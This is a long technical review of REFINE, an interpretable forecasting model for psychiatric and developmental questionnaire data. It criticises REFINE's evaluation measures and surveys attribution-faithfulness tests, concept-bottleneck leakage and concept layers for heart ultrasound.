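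Measuring an input's importance by leaving it out has the same problem. In simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), this method correctly identified the one relevant input when its correlation with a neighbouring input was 0.2. When the correlation was 0.8, the relevant input's measured importance shrank because the neighbour could largely replace it.

Activation patterns have the opposite problem, because they can assign importance to inputs that add no information. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) added an artificial input that correlated at 0.9 with a combination of the real ones but gave no further information about the outcome. Several importance measures still assigned it importance, and a pattern would too, because a pattern is a covariance. On a questionnaire where general distress raises almost every answer, nearly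 all items will have similar pattern values, which makes it hard to tell which ones the model needs.

A developer could print each item's weight next to its covariance with the outcome. For worthlessness in the last row, these would be −0.28 and 0.3. A clinician could tell from the opposite signs that the item's weight depends on its overlap with other items, and that she shouldn't read the negative weight as a sign of protection.

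## REFINE's experiments and its checks on item meaning

Strobl tested REFINE on two psychiatric studies and one study of adolescents' physical development. In each, he compared it with four other methods on forecast accuracy and on two measures meant to show whether the baseline items keep a stable meaning.

### The three studies

NAPLS-3 followed people aged 12 to 30 at high risk of psychosis at nine sites in the United States. Interviewers rated them on the 19-item Scale of Prodromal Symptoms. *Tobacco Smoking and Gray Matter Volume in Individuals at Clinical High Risk*, which used the same study, reports that items are scored from 0 (absent) to 6 (severe and psychotic). Strobl forecast scores on all 19 items for the 309 people with complete baseline data, at seven follow-ups from month 2 to month 24.

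Strobl doesn't report how many of the 309 participants attended each follow-up. *Incidence, Prevalence, and Stability of Remission in Individuals With Clinical High Risk* (Seitz-Holland, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) analysed 692 NAPLS-3 participants, of whom 484 had data at month 2 and 245 at month 24. If Strobl's group shrank at the same rate, about 216 people remained at month 2 and 109 at month 24. REFINE would then have estimated the 361 entries of its last matrix from about 109 people.

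According to Seitz-Holland and colleagues, NAPLS-3 didn't collect regular follow-up data on participants after they developed psychosis, so the missing people include some of those a clinic would most want to know about. If these participants' baseline scores didn't predict this worsening, REFINE's forecasts for similar patients will be too mild.

STAR*D was a large trial of depression treatments. Strobl used its first stage, in which everyone took the antidepressant citalopram. This gave him 3,697 patients with complete baseline answers to a 16-item questionnaire, followed for up to 16 weeks. *Model selection with uncertainty in estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) notes that patients spent different lengths of time in each stage. If some left the first stage early because the drug was failing, the data from the later weeks have the same problem as the NAPLS-3 data.

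The third dataset, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, covers 3,114 adolescents reassessed every two years for six years. Its items are 11 physical measures, including height, waist size, blood pressure, acne and testosterone.

### Rivals, ablations and resampling

Strobl compared REFINE with four other methods. AICNN is the neural network with a linear last step, and MGCV is a program that fits generalized additive models (GAMs). XGBoost and GPBoost are boosted trees, and GPBoost also accounts for grouped observations. Strobl used SHAP to get attributions from both tree methods.

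AICNN may have had too little training on NAPLS-3. Strobl trained it for 50 passes through the data in batches of 128. If each patient supplied one row, the 309 patients made at most three batches per pass, so the network updated its parameters at most 150 times. The same settings allow about 1,450 updates on STAR*D.

Strobl left out the most informative comparison, which is with an ordinary random forest that predicts the follow-up items directly. If REFINE uses one forest for all the items, its predictions should be very close to those of the ordinary forest, because B cancels. REFINE's advantage over XGBoost might therefore reflect only a difference between forests and boosting on small, noisy datasets.

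The experiments also included two ablations, versions of REFINE with one part changed. One uses a refitted decoder instead of the inverted B, and the other uses a linear preprocessor, which makes it an ordinary linear regression.

Strobl drew a bootstrap resample by picking as many patients as the dataset contains, at random with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and about 37% are left out. He trained each model on the patients drawn, tested it on those left out, and repeated this 100 times. This guards reasonably well against overfitting to particular patients, but every test patient comes from the same study as the training patients.

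The samples can also be very small. NAPLS-3 has 109 people at month 24, so each resample would train on about 69 different people and test on the other 40. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that overfitting is more likely with many predictors and few training cases, and an ordinary regression with 21 inputs and 69 people could easily overfit. So the linear version's poor forecasts on NAPLS-3 don't establish that the symptoms are related nonlinearly. A penalised regression would have been a better test. The same result on STAR*D is stronger evidence, since a resample there can contain over 2,300 different patients.

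### What the measures compute

Forward correlation is the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual item scores in the held-out patients.

For backward correlation, Strobl uses a penalised linear regression to try to reconstruct the values that each method derives from the baseline data, using the follow-up items as inputs. These are the intermediate values for REFINE and AICNN (one per item), the outputs of the curves for the GAM, and the SHAP values for the tree methods. A high correlation is supposed to mean that the method has kept a lasting signal.

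The third measure concerns item meaning. Strobl arranges each method's contributions in a matrix, with baseline items as rows and follow-up items as columns, and computes the cosine similarity between this matrix and a copy with everything off the diagonal set to zero. That simplifies to

cosine = √(sum of squared diagonal entries / sum of all squared entries).

In the invented table for mood, sleep and fatigue from the start of this report, the squared diagonal entries add up to 0.66 and all the squared entries add up to 0.81, so the cosine is 0.90. A 19-item matrix with the same number in every cell would have a cosine of 0.23. A model that forecasts no change in any item, and so ignores the other items, would have a cosine of 1.

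Strobl doesn't expect a good model to reach 1, because one symptom can affect another. He thinks the measure is most informative soon after baseline, when there has been little time for that. But this means the measure has no correct value. If bad sleep leads to fatigue within two weeks, a model that captures this effect will score lower than one that misses it.

### Results

Strobl presents the results as graphs, and his text puts a number on only one of the comparisons, a cosine above 0.8 on STAR*D. The rankings are clear, though:

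| Dataset | Forward correlation | Backward correlation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAPLS-3 | REFINE first at most follow-ups | REFINE first at every follow-up | REFINE first, most clearly at month 2 |
| STAR*D | GAM first, REFINE second | REFINE first by a wide margin | REFINE first, most clearly at weeks 2 and 4 |
| ABCD | GAM first, REFINE a close second | REFINE first by a wide margin | REFINE first by a wide margin at the first follow-up |

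REFINE was also quick. It took under five seconds on NAPLS-3 and about 30 seconds on STAR*D.

The GAM forecast better than REFINE on both of the datasets with more than 3,000 people, a result that matters more than Strobl's discussion suggests. He writes that the GAM's additive form limits its ability to capture general nonlinear relationships, and concludes that only REFINE matched or exceeded the accuracy of the other interpretable methods while preserving item meaning. But interactions between symptoms, which a forest can capture and a GAM can't, evidently added little on those two datasets. A GAM's curves also connect the patient's actual answers directly to the forecast. For STAR*D that means 256 curves, plus those for age and sex, which is a lot to read. Still, a clinic that chose the GAM would get slightly better forecasts from a model it could inspect in full.

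REFINE's clearest wins are therefore on the other two measures, and the case for it depends on what those measures detect.

A cosine of 0.8 still leaves room for a lot of mixing between items. Suppose that each of 16 follow-up items has a weight of 1 on its own baseline item and the same smaller weight on each of the other fifteen. If the cosine is 0.8, the smaller weight is 0.19. The fifteen smaller weights add up to 2.9, so for a patient who is one point worse on every item, the other items together contribute almost three times as much as the matching one.

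### The same forecasts can get different scores

Backward correlation is very close to REFINE's training objective. The forest is trained to predict a linear combination of the follow-up items, and backward correlation measures how well a linear combination of those items can reproduce the forest's output. A high score on held-out patients is some evidence that the forest has learned its target, but the measure isn't a neutral basis for comparing REFINE with methods that weren't trained on that target.

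The choice of what to reconstruct also matters. In a linear model, the SHAP values for an input are the patients' raw answers, shifted and rescaled, so reconstructing them means reconstructing all the noise in those answers. If Strobl had reconstructed XGBoost's forecasts instead of its SHAP values, XGBoost's backward correlation would, with enough data, have been at least as high as its forward correlation, because the best combination of all the follow-up items tracks a forecast at least as closely as any one of them does alone.

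A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Like the earlier derivations, it follows from the definitions and isn't a published finding. In a 16-item questionnaire, every item has a standard deviation of 1 and all relations are linear. Any two items correlate at 0.3 within a visit. Between baseline and follow-up, each item correlates at 0.285 with itself and at 0.201 with every other item. The best forecast of any follow-up item is then 0.15 times the same item at baseline plus 0.03 times each of the other fifteen baseline items.

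Suppose that REFINE learns this forecast perfectly, and so does a second model, which an analyst reads through SHAP:

| Measure | REFINE | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward correlation | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Backward correlation | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Cosine | 0.98, calculated from the decoder | 0.79 |

The two models give every patient the same forecasts. REFINE still looks much better on both of the other measures.

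It reaches these high scores by losing the meaning of the items. In this example, one more point on the sleep question raises stabilised sleep by 0.036, and one more point on any other question raises it by 0.022, so the fifteen other answers together have nine times the influence of the sleep answer. Any two stabilised items correlate at 0.997, although the raw items correlate at only 0.3. All sixteen stabilised items are practically the total score. The total persists better between the visits than any single symptom (it correlates at 0.6), which explains the high backward correlation. The decoder then recovers the differences between items by magnifying what little is left of them, with weights of 7.9 on the diagonal and −0.42 everywhere else, which is why its cosine is so high.

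The example shows that the stabilised items in NAPLS-3 or STAR*D could have collapsed in this way while REFINE's scores still looked excellent. It doesn't show that they did, and no real questionnaire is as uniform as the one in the example. The correlations between the stabilised items would show whether they collapsed, but Strobl doesn't report them, though they take one line of code to compute.

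### What is in the contribution matrix

The cosine of 0.98 in the example assumes that REFINE's contribution matrix is its decoder, but Strobl never defines the matrix. For XGBoost and GPBoost, the contributions presumably come from SHAP, which covers everything between the patient's answers and the forecast. For REFINE, they might come from the decoder alone or from the forest and the decoder together. If they come from the decoder alone, the comparison is uneven because REFINE's contributions leave out the forest.

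In one ablation on NAPLS-3, refitting the decoder lowered the cosine but left the backward correlation unchanged, as expected, since the forest was the same. The matrix therefore depends on the decoder, but this result doesn't show whether it also includes the forest. Strobl has released R code for REFINE, but his paper doesn't settle the question.

The cosine is not a good test of item meaning in either case. If the matrix is the decoder alone, the degenerate model, whose decoder only copies finished forecasts, gets a perfect score of 1, even if those forecasts are random. If the matrix covers the whole model, B cancels out, and the matrix depends only on how the answers affect the forecasts. Swapping the stabilised mood and sleep values, along with the matching rows of the decoder, would then leave the score unchanged even though both labels would be wrong.

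A more direct check would be to change only a patient's sleep answer and measure how much stabilised sleep changes compared with the other stabilised values. None of Strobl's experiments do this. He also didn't ask clinicians to read a coefficient matrix, so we don't know whether they would understand it correctly.

### Calibration and new sites

Forward correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Strobl makes this point himself in *Predicting the Predictable in the Psychiatric High Risk*, a 2025 conference poster about a different method. In his illustration, one set of forecasts has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome and a mean squared error of 1.2, while another has a correlation of 0 and a mean squared error of 0.2. He prefers the first set because it separates patients who will do well from those who won't. That is reasonable if a clinic only wants to rank its patients.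 But REFINE is meant to give a score for each symptom, and a doctor who sees a suspiciousness score of 4 will want to know how far off it is likely to be.

Seitz-Holland and colleagues report that the mean total for positive symptoms in NAPLS-3 was 12.9 at baseline and 6.9 among those still attending at month 24. A model that missed this improvement entirely would forecast about six points too high on average, yet its forecasts could still correlate very well with the actual scores. REFINE fits each follow-up separately, so it should get the average roughly right within this study, but a clinic whose patients improve more slowly could receive forecasts that are consistently too low.

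Smucny, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning*, trained several models on NAPLS-3 and tested them on NAPLS-2, an earlier study by the same consortium. The models predicted who would develop psychosis, which is not what REFINE forecasts. The random forest's AUC fell from 0.96 on NAPLS-3 to 0.69 on NAPLS-2, while logistic regression's fell only from 0.68 to 0.66. The random forest identified 79% of the people who developed psychosis in NAPLS-3, but only 41% in NAPLS-2. Smucny and colleagues suspect overfitting, but also point out that the two groups differed on most of the inputs.

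This is a bad sign for any design that relies on a forest trained on a few hundred people, though Strobl's bootstrap estimate may be more realistic than the earlier 0.96. REFINE has not been tested on outside data, which is common. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* cites a review of 153 machine-learning applications in mental health, of which 13.7% attempted such a test. Datasets of similar size can be enough for one. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* trained models of antipsychotic response on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group and checked calibration. For total symptom severity, the correlations were 0.4 to 0.68 within the groups and 0.4 to 0.5 across them.

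## Testing whether an attribution matches the model

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Strobl's measures don't test this, since two models that make identical forecasts can score very differently on them. Medical plausibility doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a faulty attribution method can produce a plausible list, and a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something absurd should look absurd. In *INTERVenE*, Oded and Shahar (2026) trained a network to predict complications in intensive-care patients with diabetes and averaged its attributions across 300 of these patients. Severely low albumin, a well-known marker of mortality, raised the predicted risk of death the most. This result is plausible, but it doesn't show that the attributions are faithful. Oded and Shahar caution that their attribution scores aren't a complete account of any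 single prediction.

### Removing inputs and measuring the change

The most direct test is to remove the inputs ranked highest in an explanation and measure how much the prediction changes. Suppose a model predicts a 70% risk of death for a patient, and the explanation lists five important inputs. Removing those five lowers the predicted risk to 30%. This drop of 0.40 is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a larger drop is better. Keeping only those five inputs lowers the predicted risk from 70% to 65%. This drop of 0.05 is the explanation's sufficiency, and a smaller drop is better because it means the five inputs are nearly enough to produce the original prediction by themselves.

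In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both measures on MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. They trained three networks on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They ran six attribution methods on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples, along with a baseline that highlighted inputs at random. To compare methods, they multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which gives 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 in the example above.

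| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer (attention weighted by gradients) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Chefer's method has only six comparisons because it needs attention layers, which one of the three networks lacked. Three established methods sometimes did worse than random highlighting. This is the most worrying result, because a hospital that picked one of them for its popularity could have been showing its doctors uninformative highlights.

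The methods also differed greatly in running time. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and Chefer's method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME for such networks. This advice doesn't apply to REFINE, because the two leading methods need gradients, and a forest's output changes in steps, so it has no useful gradients. Strobl's experiments used a version of SHAP made for trees, which is much faster than the general one.

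Testers who remove inputs one at a time can also wrongly conclude that an input doesn't matter when another input can stand in for it. For example, a model might base its forecast on the higher of a patient's scores for low mood and feelings of worthlessness. If the patient scores 3 on both, removing either score doesn't change the forecast, but removing both changes it a great deal.

### A fast attribution checked against exact removal

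Removing inputs one at a time is slow when there are thousands, so many methods estimate the effect instead. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, checked how accurate such an estimate was. Their model uses discharge notes from intensive care to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal state into thousands of features, and a language model names each feature, such as "palliative care".

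The method scores a concept by multiplying the amount of it in the note by the slope of the model's output with respect to that amount. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all the concepts. A score is exact if the output is a straight-line function of the amount, but not if the function curves. For example, if the output is the square of the amount and the amount is 1, the slope is 2 and so the score is 2, but removing the concept would lower the output by only 1.

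Mu and Chen took 30 notes with predicted risks between 5% and 95%. In each, they removed about 180 concepts one at a time, choosing the most active or highest-scoring ones. The estimated and exact effects had an average rank correlation of 0.976, so the method put the concepts in almost the right order. The mean relative error was 0.38, so the estimated sizes were much less reliable. A concept whose removal would change the output by 0.10 might easily get a score of 0.06 or 0.14. An auditor can use these scores to choose which concepts to examine, but should run the exact removal before quoting a number.

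Removing a concept changes the model's internal state but not the text of the note, so it doesn't show what the model would predict if a doctor had written a different note. It also can't establish that the concept is named correctly or that the model should use it. In Mu and Chen's longer list, the concept that raised predicted risk the most was a soft abdomen, which doctors normally record as a reassuring finding.

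A model with a linear decoder always passes this check, because removing a stabilised item changes the forecast by exactly the item's value times its coefficient, which makes the relative error 0. REFINE would pass, but so would the version whose stabilised items are random, so a useful test has to start from the patient's answers.

### Patients who could not exist

A questionnaire model needs a value for every item, so removing an answer means replacing it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to use values from other patients' records. The model then makes forecasts from records that combine two patients' answers.

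When items are correlated, many of these mixtures are unlike any real patient. Suppose low mood and worthlessness correlate at 0.8, both scores follow a bell curve, and a patient is two standard deviations above average on both. Among real patients with that mood score, only about 1 in 260 would have an average or lower score for worthlessness. If this patient's worthlessness score is replaced with a random patient's, half of the resulting mixtures will have an average or lower score. A forest's training data include almost nobody like this, so its forecasts for these mixtures are largely arbitrary, and the measured importance of worthlessness depends on those forecasts.

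There are several ways to avoid this, but each has a cost:

- **Draw the replacement from similar patients.** The mixtures are then realistic, but somebody has to model how all the items vary together. Nine PHQ-9 items with four possible answers have 262,144 combinations, far more than any study has patients. The method can also give credit to an item the model never uses, because that item is correlated with one it does use.
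- **Retrain without the item.** This needs no invented patients, but the new model may rely on a neighbouring item instead, so the result describes the data more than the original model. REFINE takes seconds to retrain. Oded and Shahar's faster network takes 8 to 12 hours.
- **Remove related items together.** Replacing mood and worthlessness with another patient's pair of answers keeps the pair realistic. The tester then learns how much the pair matters, but not each item.
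- **Change the answer by one point.** The edited patient stays close to a real one, and the model stays the same. The result holds only for small changes, and a forest may not react at all if no tree splits between the two answers.

For a claim about individual items in a particular model, the one-point change is the best of these.

### Randomising the model

Some explanations barely depend on the model. A tester can check for this by replacing the model's learned parameters with random numbers and computing the explanation again. For a forest of decision trees, she could shuffle the leaf values. If the explanation stays almost the same, it can't be describing what the model learned.

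Randomising the model catches errors that other tests miss. In some of Gjølbye and colleagues' image tests, edge detectors did about as well as the best attribution methods, but they would fail this test because they never use the model. Fan and colleagues' random baseline serves a different purpose because it randomises the highlighting rather than the model.

Passing the test is weak evidence for an explanation, and much less informative than failing it, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong about it. REFINE's coefficient matrix fails when presented as an explanation of the whole model, because scrambling the forest leaves every coefficient unchanged. The matrix does depend on the data, since shuffling the follow-up scores among the patients before training would change it drastically.

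### Retraining on resampled patients

If a study had recruited different patients from the same clinics, it would have produced a different model. To see how much the attributions would change, a researcher draws bootstrap resamples, trains a model on each and compares the models' attributions.

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained neural networks on resampled versions of three clinical datasets. One dataset came from the Framingham study of heart disease, with 4,434 participants and six inputs: sex, age, cholesterol, body mass index, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. SHAP ranked the two blood pressure inputs as the most important in one of these models and the least important in some of the others. Two doctors who saw different models could therefore have reached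 opposite conclusions about the importance of blood pressure.

Part of the reason may be that the two readings usually rise and fall together, so a network can rely on either. The attributions may also be perfectly faithful, each to a different model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is, because they add up to its prediction. It also plots the SHAP values for age of one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Some values are positive and others negative, even among patients of almost the same age.

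Hwang and colleagues separated two sources of variation in SHAP's attributions by retraining the model with SHAP's settings fixed, and by rerunning SHAP on one trained model with new background patients. One of their datasets has 392 patients and eight inputs for predicting diabetes. With a transformer network on these data, at least one of the three top-ranked inputs differed in 30% of the comparisons between reruns of SHAP, but the first-ranked input stayed the same about 96% of the time. On the small datasets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, and on the large ones it generally caused less.

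Stable attributions can still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the background patients with a few typical profiles, which made SHAP's results much more stable. But on a credit dataset, the top three inputs differed from those obtained with the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

These tests can take a lot of computing time. One of Hwang and colleagues' SHAP runs, covering 9,000 people, took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, and they recommend several runs. Oded and Shahar leave stability across random starting points to future work. Retraining their faster network a hundred times would take at least a month on their single processor. Strobl would need no further training, because he already trained REFINE on 100 resamples of each dataset. He could print the range of each coefficient next to its value, but he doesn't report these ranges.

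### Planting a known answer

With real patients, nobody knows which inputs the explanation should identify. Researchers can instead create synthetic data in which the outcome depends on inputs they chose, train a model on that data, and check whether the explanation identifies those inputs.

Matijevic and Yau could have tested an attribution method on their simulated data, which had 4,000 patients and 15 inputs, only ten of which affected the outcome. If the network had learned to ignore the other five, a good method should have given them almost no importance. But they used the simulation only to study predictions, and computed SHAP values only for the real datasets.

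That proviso matters because the planted answer describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. If a network mistakenly relies on a useless input, a faithful explanation must include that input, yet the test will count this as an error. Suppressor variables cause a similar dispute. The safest version of the test plants the answer in the model itself. A tester can write a small formula by hand, such as "0.5 times sleep plus 0.1 times mood", and apply the attribution method to it. The right answer is then certain, but a method that works on a simple formula may still fail on a forest.

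### An end-to-end test for a linear decoder

Strobl wants coefficients that readers can interpret "directly in terms of the questionnaire items". A test of this claim has to start with a raw answer and follow it through both steps. It could run as follows:

1. Take patients the model wasn't trained on. Raise one answer by one point, leave everything else alone, and then do the same with a one-point decrease. Skip any change that goes off the scale or creates a combination far from any real patient.
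2. Run the preprocessor on the original and edited answers, and record the change in every stabilised item, including those with other labels.
3. Run the decoder and record the change in every forecast.
4. Compare the changes in the forecasts with the edited item's row of the coefficient matrix.
5. Repeat for every item, for age and sex, and for models trained on resampled data.

This is cheap. For 309 patients and 19 items, it needs at most 11,742 extra forecasts for each follow-up, before the resampling.

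Step 4 should allow for two kinds of reader. One takes the printed coefficient as the effect of a one-point change in the answer. The other knows that stabilised items are shrunken, and multiplies the coefficient by the amount the item's own stabilised value moved. The earlier two-item model, in which all relations are linear, gives these results:

| Answer raised by one point | Forecast | Printed coefficient | Rescaled coefficient | Actual change |
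|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Mood | 1.79 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mood | Sleep | −0.71 | −0.26 | 0.10 |
| Sleep | Mood | −0.36 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sleep | Sleep | 2.14 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The rescaled coefficients are close for the effect of each item on itself but have the wrong sign for the effect of one item on the other. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as in the model whose decoder only copies finished forecasts, would do better here. Its rescaled coefficients would exactly match the effect of each item on itself and give 0 for the other two effects, which is closer to 0.10 and 0.20 than the negative numbers are. Any test should include this matrix as a baseline, because readers can't learn anything useful about how one symptom affects the forecast of another from a table that does no better.

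The claim of item-level transparency would be supported if changing the sleep answer mostly changed stabilised sleep, and if the rescaled coefficients predicted the sign and approximate size of the changes in the forecast. The results would also have to be similar for most patients, since one matrix is meant to apply to everyone, and remain similar after retraining. No accepted thresholds exist, so the developers should set their own before looking at the results. A reasonable minimum would be the correct sign for nine out of ten effects large enough to matter to a clinician.

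The claim would fail if other stabilised items changed as much as the one with the matching label, or if the signs were often wrong. It would also fail if the same change in an answer raised the forecast for some patients and lowered it for others, since a single coefficient can't describe both effects.

The hypothetical 16-item questionnaire from the previous section, on which REFINE reached a cosine of 0.98, would fail this test badly. When one answer changes, the matching stabilised item accounts for only about a tenth of the total change. All 240 coefficients linking different items are negative, although the actual effects are all positive. The test would also detect swapped mood and sleep labels in a model, which the cosine may not reveal.

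REFINE could still pass the test on another questionnaire. If the model were linear and the items were unrelated to each other, both within and between visits, each answer would change only its own stabilised value, and the rescaled coefficients would be exactly right. The more the symptoms overlap, the less a developer can assume that the coefficients are right, so each questionnaire and each follow-up time needs its own test.

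## Named concepts that carry more or less than their names

A patient's stabilised sleep value can't be checked against a known correct value, and many other splits into preprocessor and decoder would give the same forecasts as REFINE. Concept bottleneck models instead start from intermediate values that people can check. For example, dermatologists might record whether each training image of a skin lesion contains streaks or dots. An encoder, usually a neural network, learns to predict these concepts from the image. A second step, the head, predicts melanoma from the concepts alone. The head is often linear, which gives the model the familiar form *h*(*x*)β.

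Suppose the head is (with invented numbers)

log-odds of melanoma = −3 + 2 × streaks + 1.5 × dots

For one image, the encoder outputs 0.2 for streaks and 0.8 for dots, which gives log-odds of −1.4 and a probability of 20%. A dermatologist who can plainly see streaks replaces the 0.2 with 1, and the probability rises to 55%. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. A doctor can't do the same with REFINE because she can't know the correct stabilised value.

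### Training the encoder and the head

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train such a model. Here *c* denotes the true concepts, *y* the true label, *g* the encoder and *f* the head. L_c measures the error in the concepts and L_y the error in the label.

- **Independent:** the encoder minimises L_c(*g*(*x*), *c*), and the head minimises L_y(*f*(*c*), *y*), learning from the true concepts.
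- **Sequential:** the encoder is the same, but the head minimises L_y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), learning from the encoder's outputs.
- **Joint:** both steps together minimise λL_c(*g*(*x*), *c*) + L_y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).

In joint training, the encoder can adjust the concept values to help the head predict the label. The weight λ limits this, much as it does in AICNN. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network. The concept values can be yes-or-no answers ("hard"), probabilities ("soft") or log-odds ("logits").

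### A concept that gives away the label

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the main danger with artificial data in which *y* is 1 if either of two concepts is present (*y* = c₁ OR c₂). An encoder could produce these values for the first concept (the numbers are invented):

| True c₁ | True c₂ | Label *y* | Encoder's value for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
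| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the encoder classifies c₁ correctly every time. But a head could predict the label perfectly without c₂ by checking whether the value for c₁ exceeds 0.25. The value contains information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. In the soft models that Parisini and colleagues trained jointly, the values for c₁ already varied with c₂ and *y* when λ was 1. When λ was 0.01, they followed the label more closely than they followed the concept.

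Leakage can cause a correct intervention to produce a wrong prediction. In the second row, a user who knows that c₁ is absent replaces 0.45 with 0, and the head's prediction changes from 1, which was correct, to 0.

To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues use entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(*y*) is the uncertainty about *y* in bits, and the mutual information I(*a*; *y*) is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces it. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that the encoder's value ĉᵢ gives about the label compared with the true concept:

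CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; *y*) − I(cᵢ; *y*)] / H(*y*))

If the four rows of the table are equally common, H(*y*) is 0.81 bits. The true c₁ removes 0.31 bits (38%) of this and the encoder's value removes all of it, so the score for c₁ is 0.62.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) is the extra information that two values give about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

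In the example, the two true concepts are unrelated, so the second term is 0. If the encoder's value for c₂ is correct, the score is 0.41. REFINE's stabilised items can have the same fault, as they did in the hypothetical 16-item questionnaire.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on a set of computer-generated images, and both predicted nearly every concept and label correctly. When all the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model stayed fully accurate, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and it was weakest on the only medical dataset, a collection of skin-lesion images.

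*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure, I(*y*; ĉ | *c*), the information that all the encoder's values together give about the label once the true concepts are known. In the OR example this is 0, because c₁ and c₂ already determine *y*. The measure detects information from outside the concept set but not information that has moved from one concept to another. Someone reading the weight of a single concept needs to know about both kinds of information.

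### Why models leak

Parisini and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values made the models learn the task badly. Logits leaked more than probabilities because they leave more room for extra information.

Removing some of the concepts from the training data increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The paper's clinical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the encoder finds hints of spread in the image, joint training will encode them in the value for tumour grade. A pathologist who then corrects the grade also deletes what the model had inferred about the spread.

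A linear head can cause leakage even when no concept is missing. Take the small tree from earlier, which forecasts 2 for patients with both low mood and bad sleep and 1 for everyone else. No linear formula can reproduce it from yes-or-no concepts. But a jointly trained encoder could output these values:

| True concepts | Value for low mood | Value for bad sleep | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
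| Low mood only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad sleep only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, and the linear head 1 + (sum − 0.6)/1.4 now gives exactly the right forecast in all four cases. The encoder now computes the interaction between mood and sleep, but the printed head still gives each concept one fixed weight, as if the two acted separately.

When Parisini and colleagues gave linear heads tasks they could not learn from the true concepts, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, and strong concept supervision generally didn't prevent it. The nine comparisons come from only three datasets, and one of those is doubtful. Its label, as printed, is 1 when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ is at least 2. A linear head can compute this exactly by checking whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3, yet the paper reports an accuracy of 69% for a linear head trained on the true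 concepts. Either the formula or the training must differ from the description. The mechanism behind the leakage doesn't depend on that dataset. In any design where a flexible first step feeds a linear last one, making the last step simple enough to read means that training can favor hiding the rest of the calculation in the first step.

Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts before building the full model. If only the linear head does badly, the developer can expect leakage from using it. If even complex heads do badly, the concept set is missing information needed for the prediction.

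### Heart volumes without a scale

An intermediate value can also carry too little. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, studied ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Cardiologists calculate it from the ventricle's volume when full (end-diastolic) and after contraction (end-systolic):

ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

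Han and Kim trained a network to estimate the two volumes from ultrasound videos, then applied this formula to those estimates alone. On 1,276 test videos, the average error was 6.89 percentage points, compared with 7.13 for a network that predicted ejection fraction directly. The difference is within the margin of error, so using only the two volumes did not measurably reduce accuracy. Neither model was very accurate. Predicting the same value for everyone gives an error of 9.10, and an established video network reached 4.81.

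The predicted volumes were useless. Their standard deviations were 0.1 mL, while those of the true volumes were 35.7 mL (contracted) and 45.7 mL (full). The predictions for full ventricles all fell between 1.6 and 2.0 mL, although the true average was 91.6 mL.

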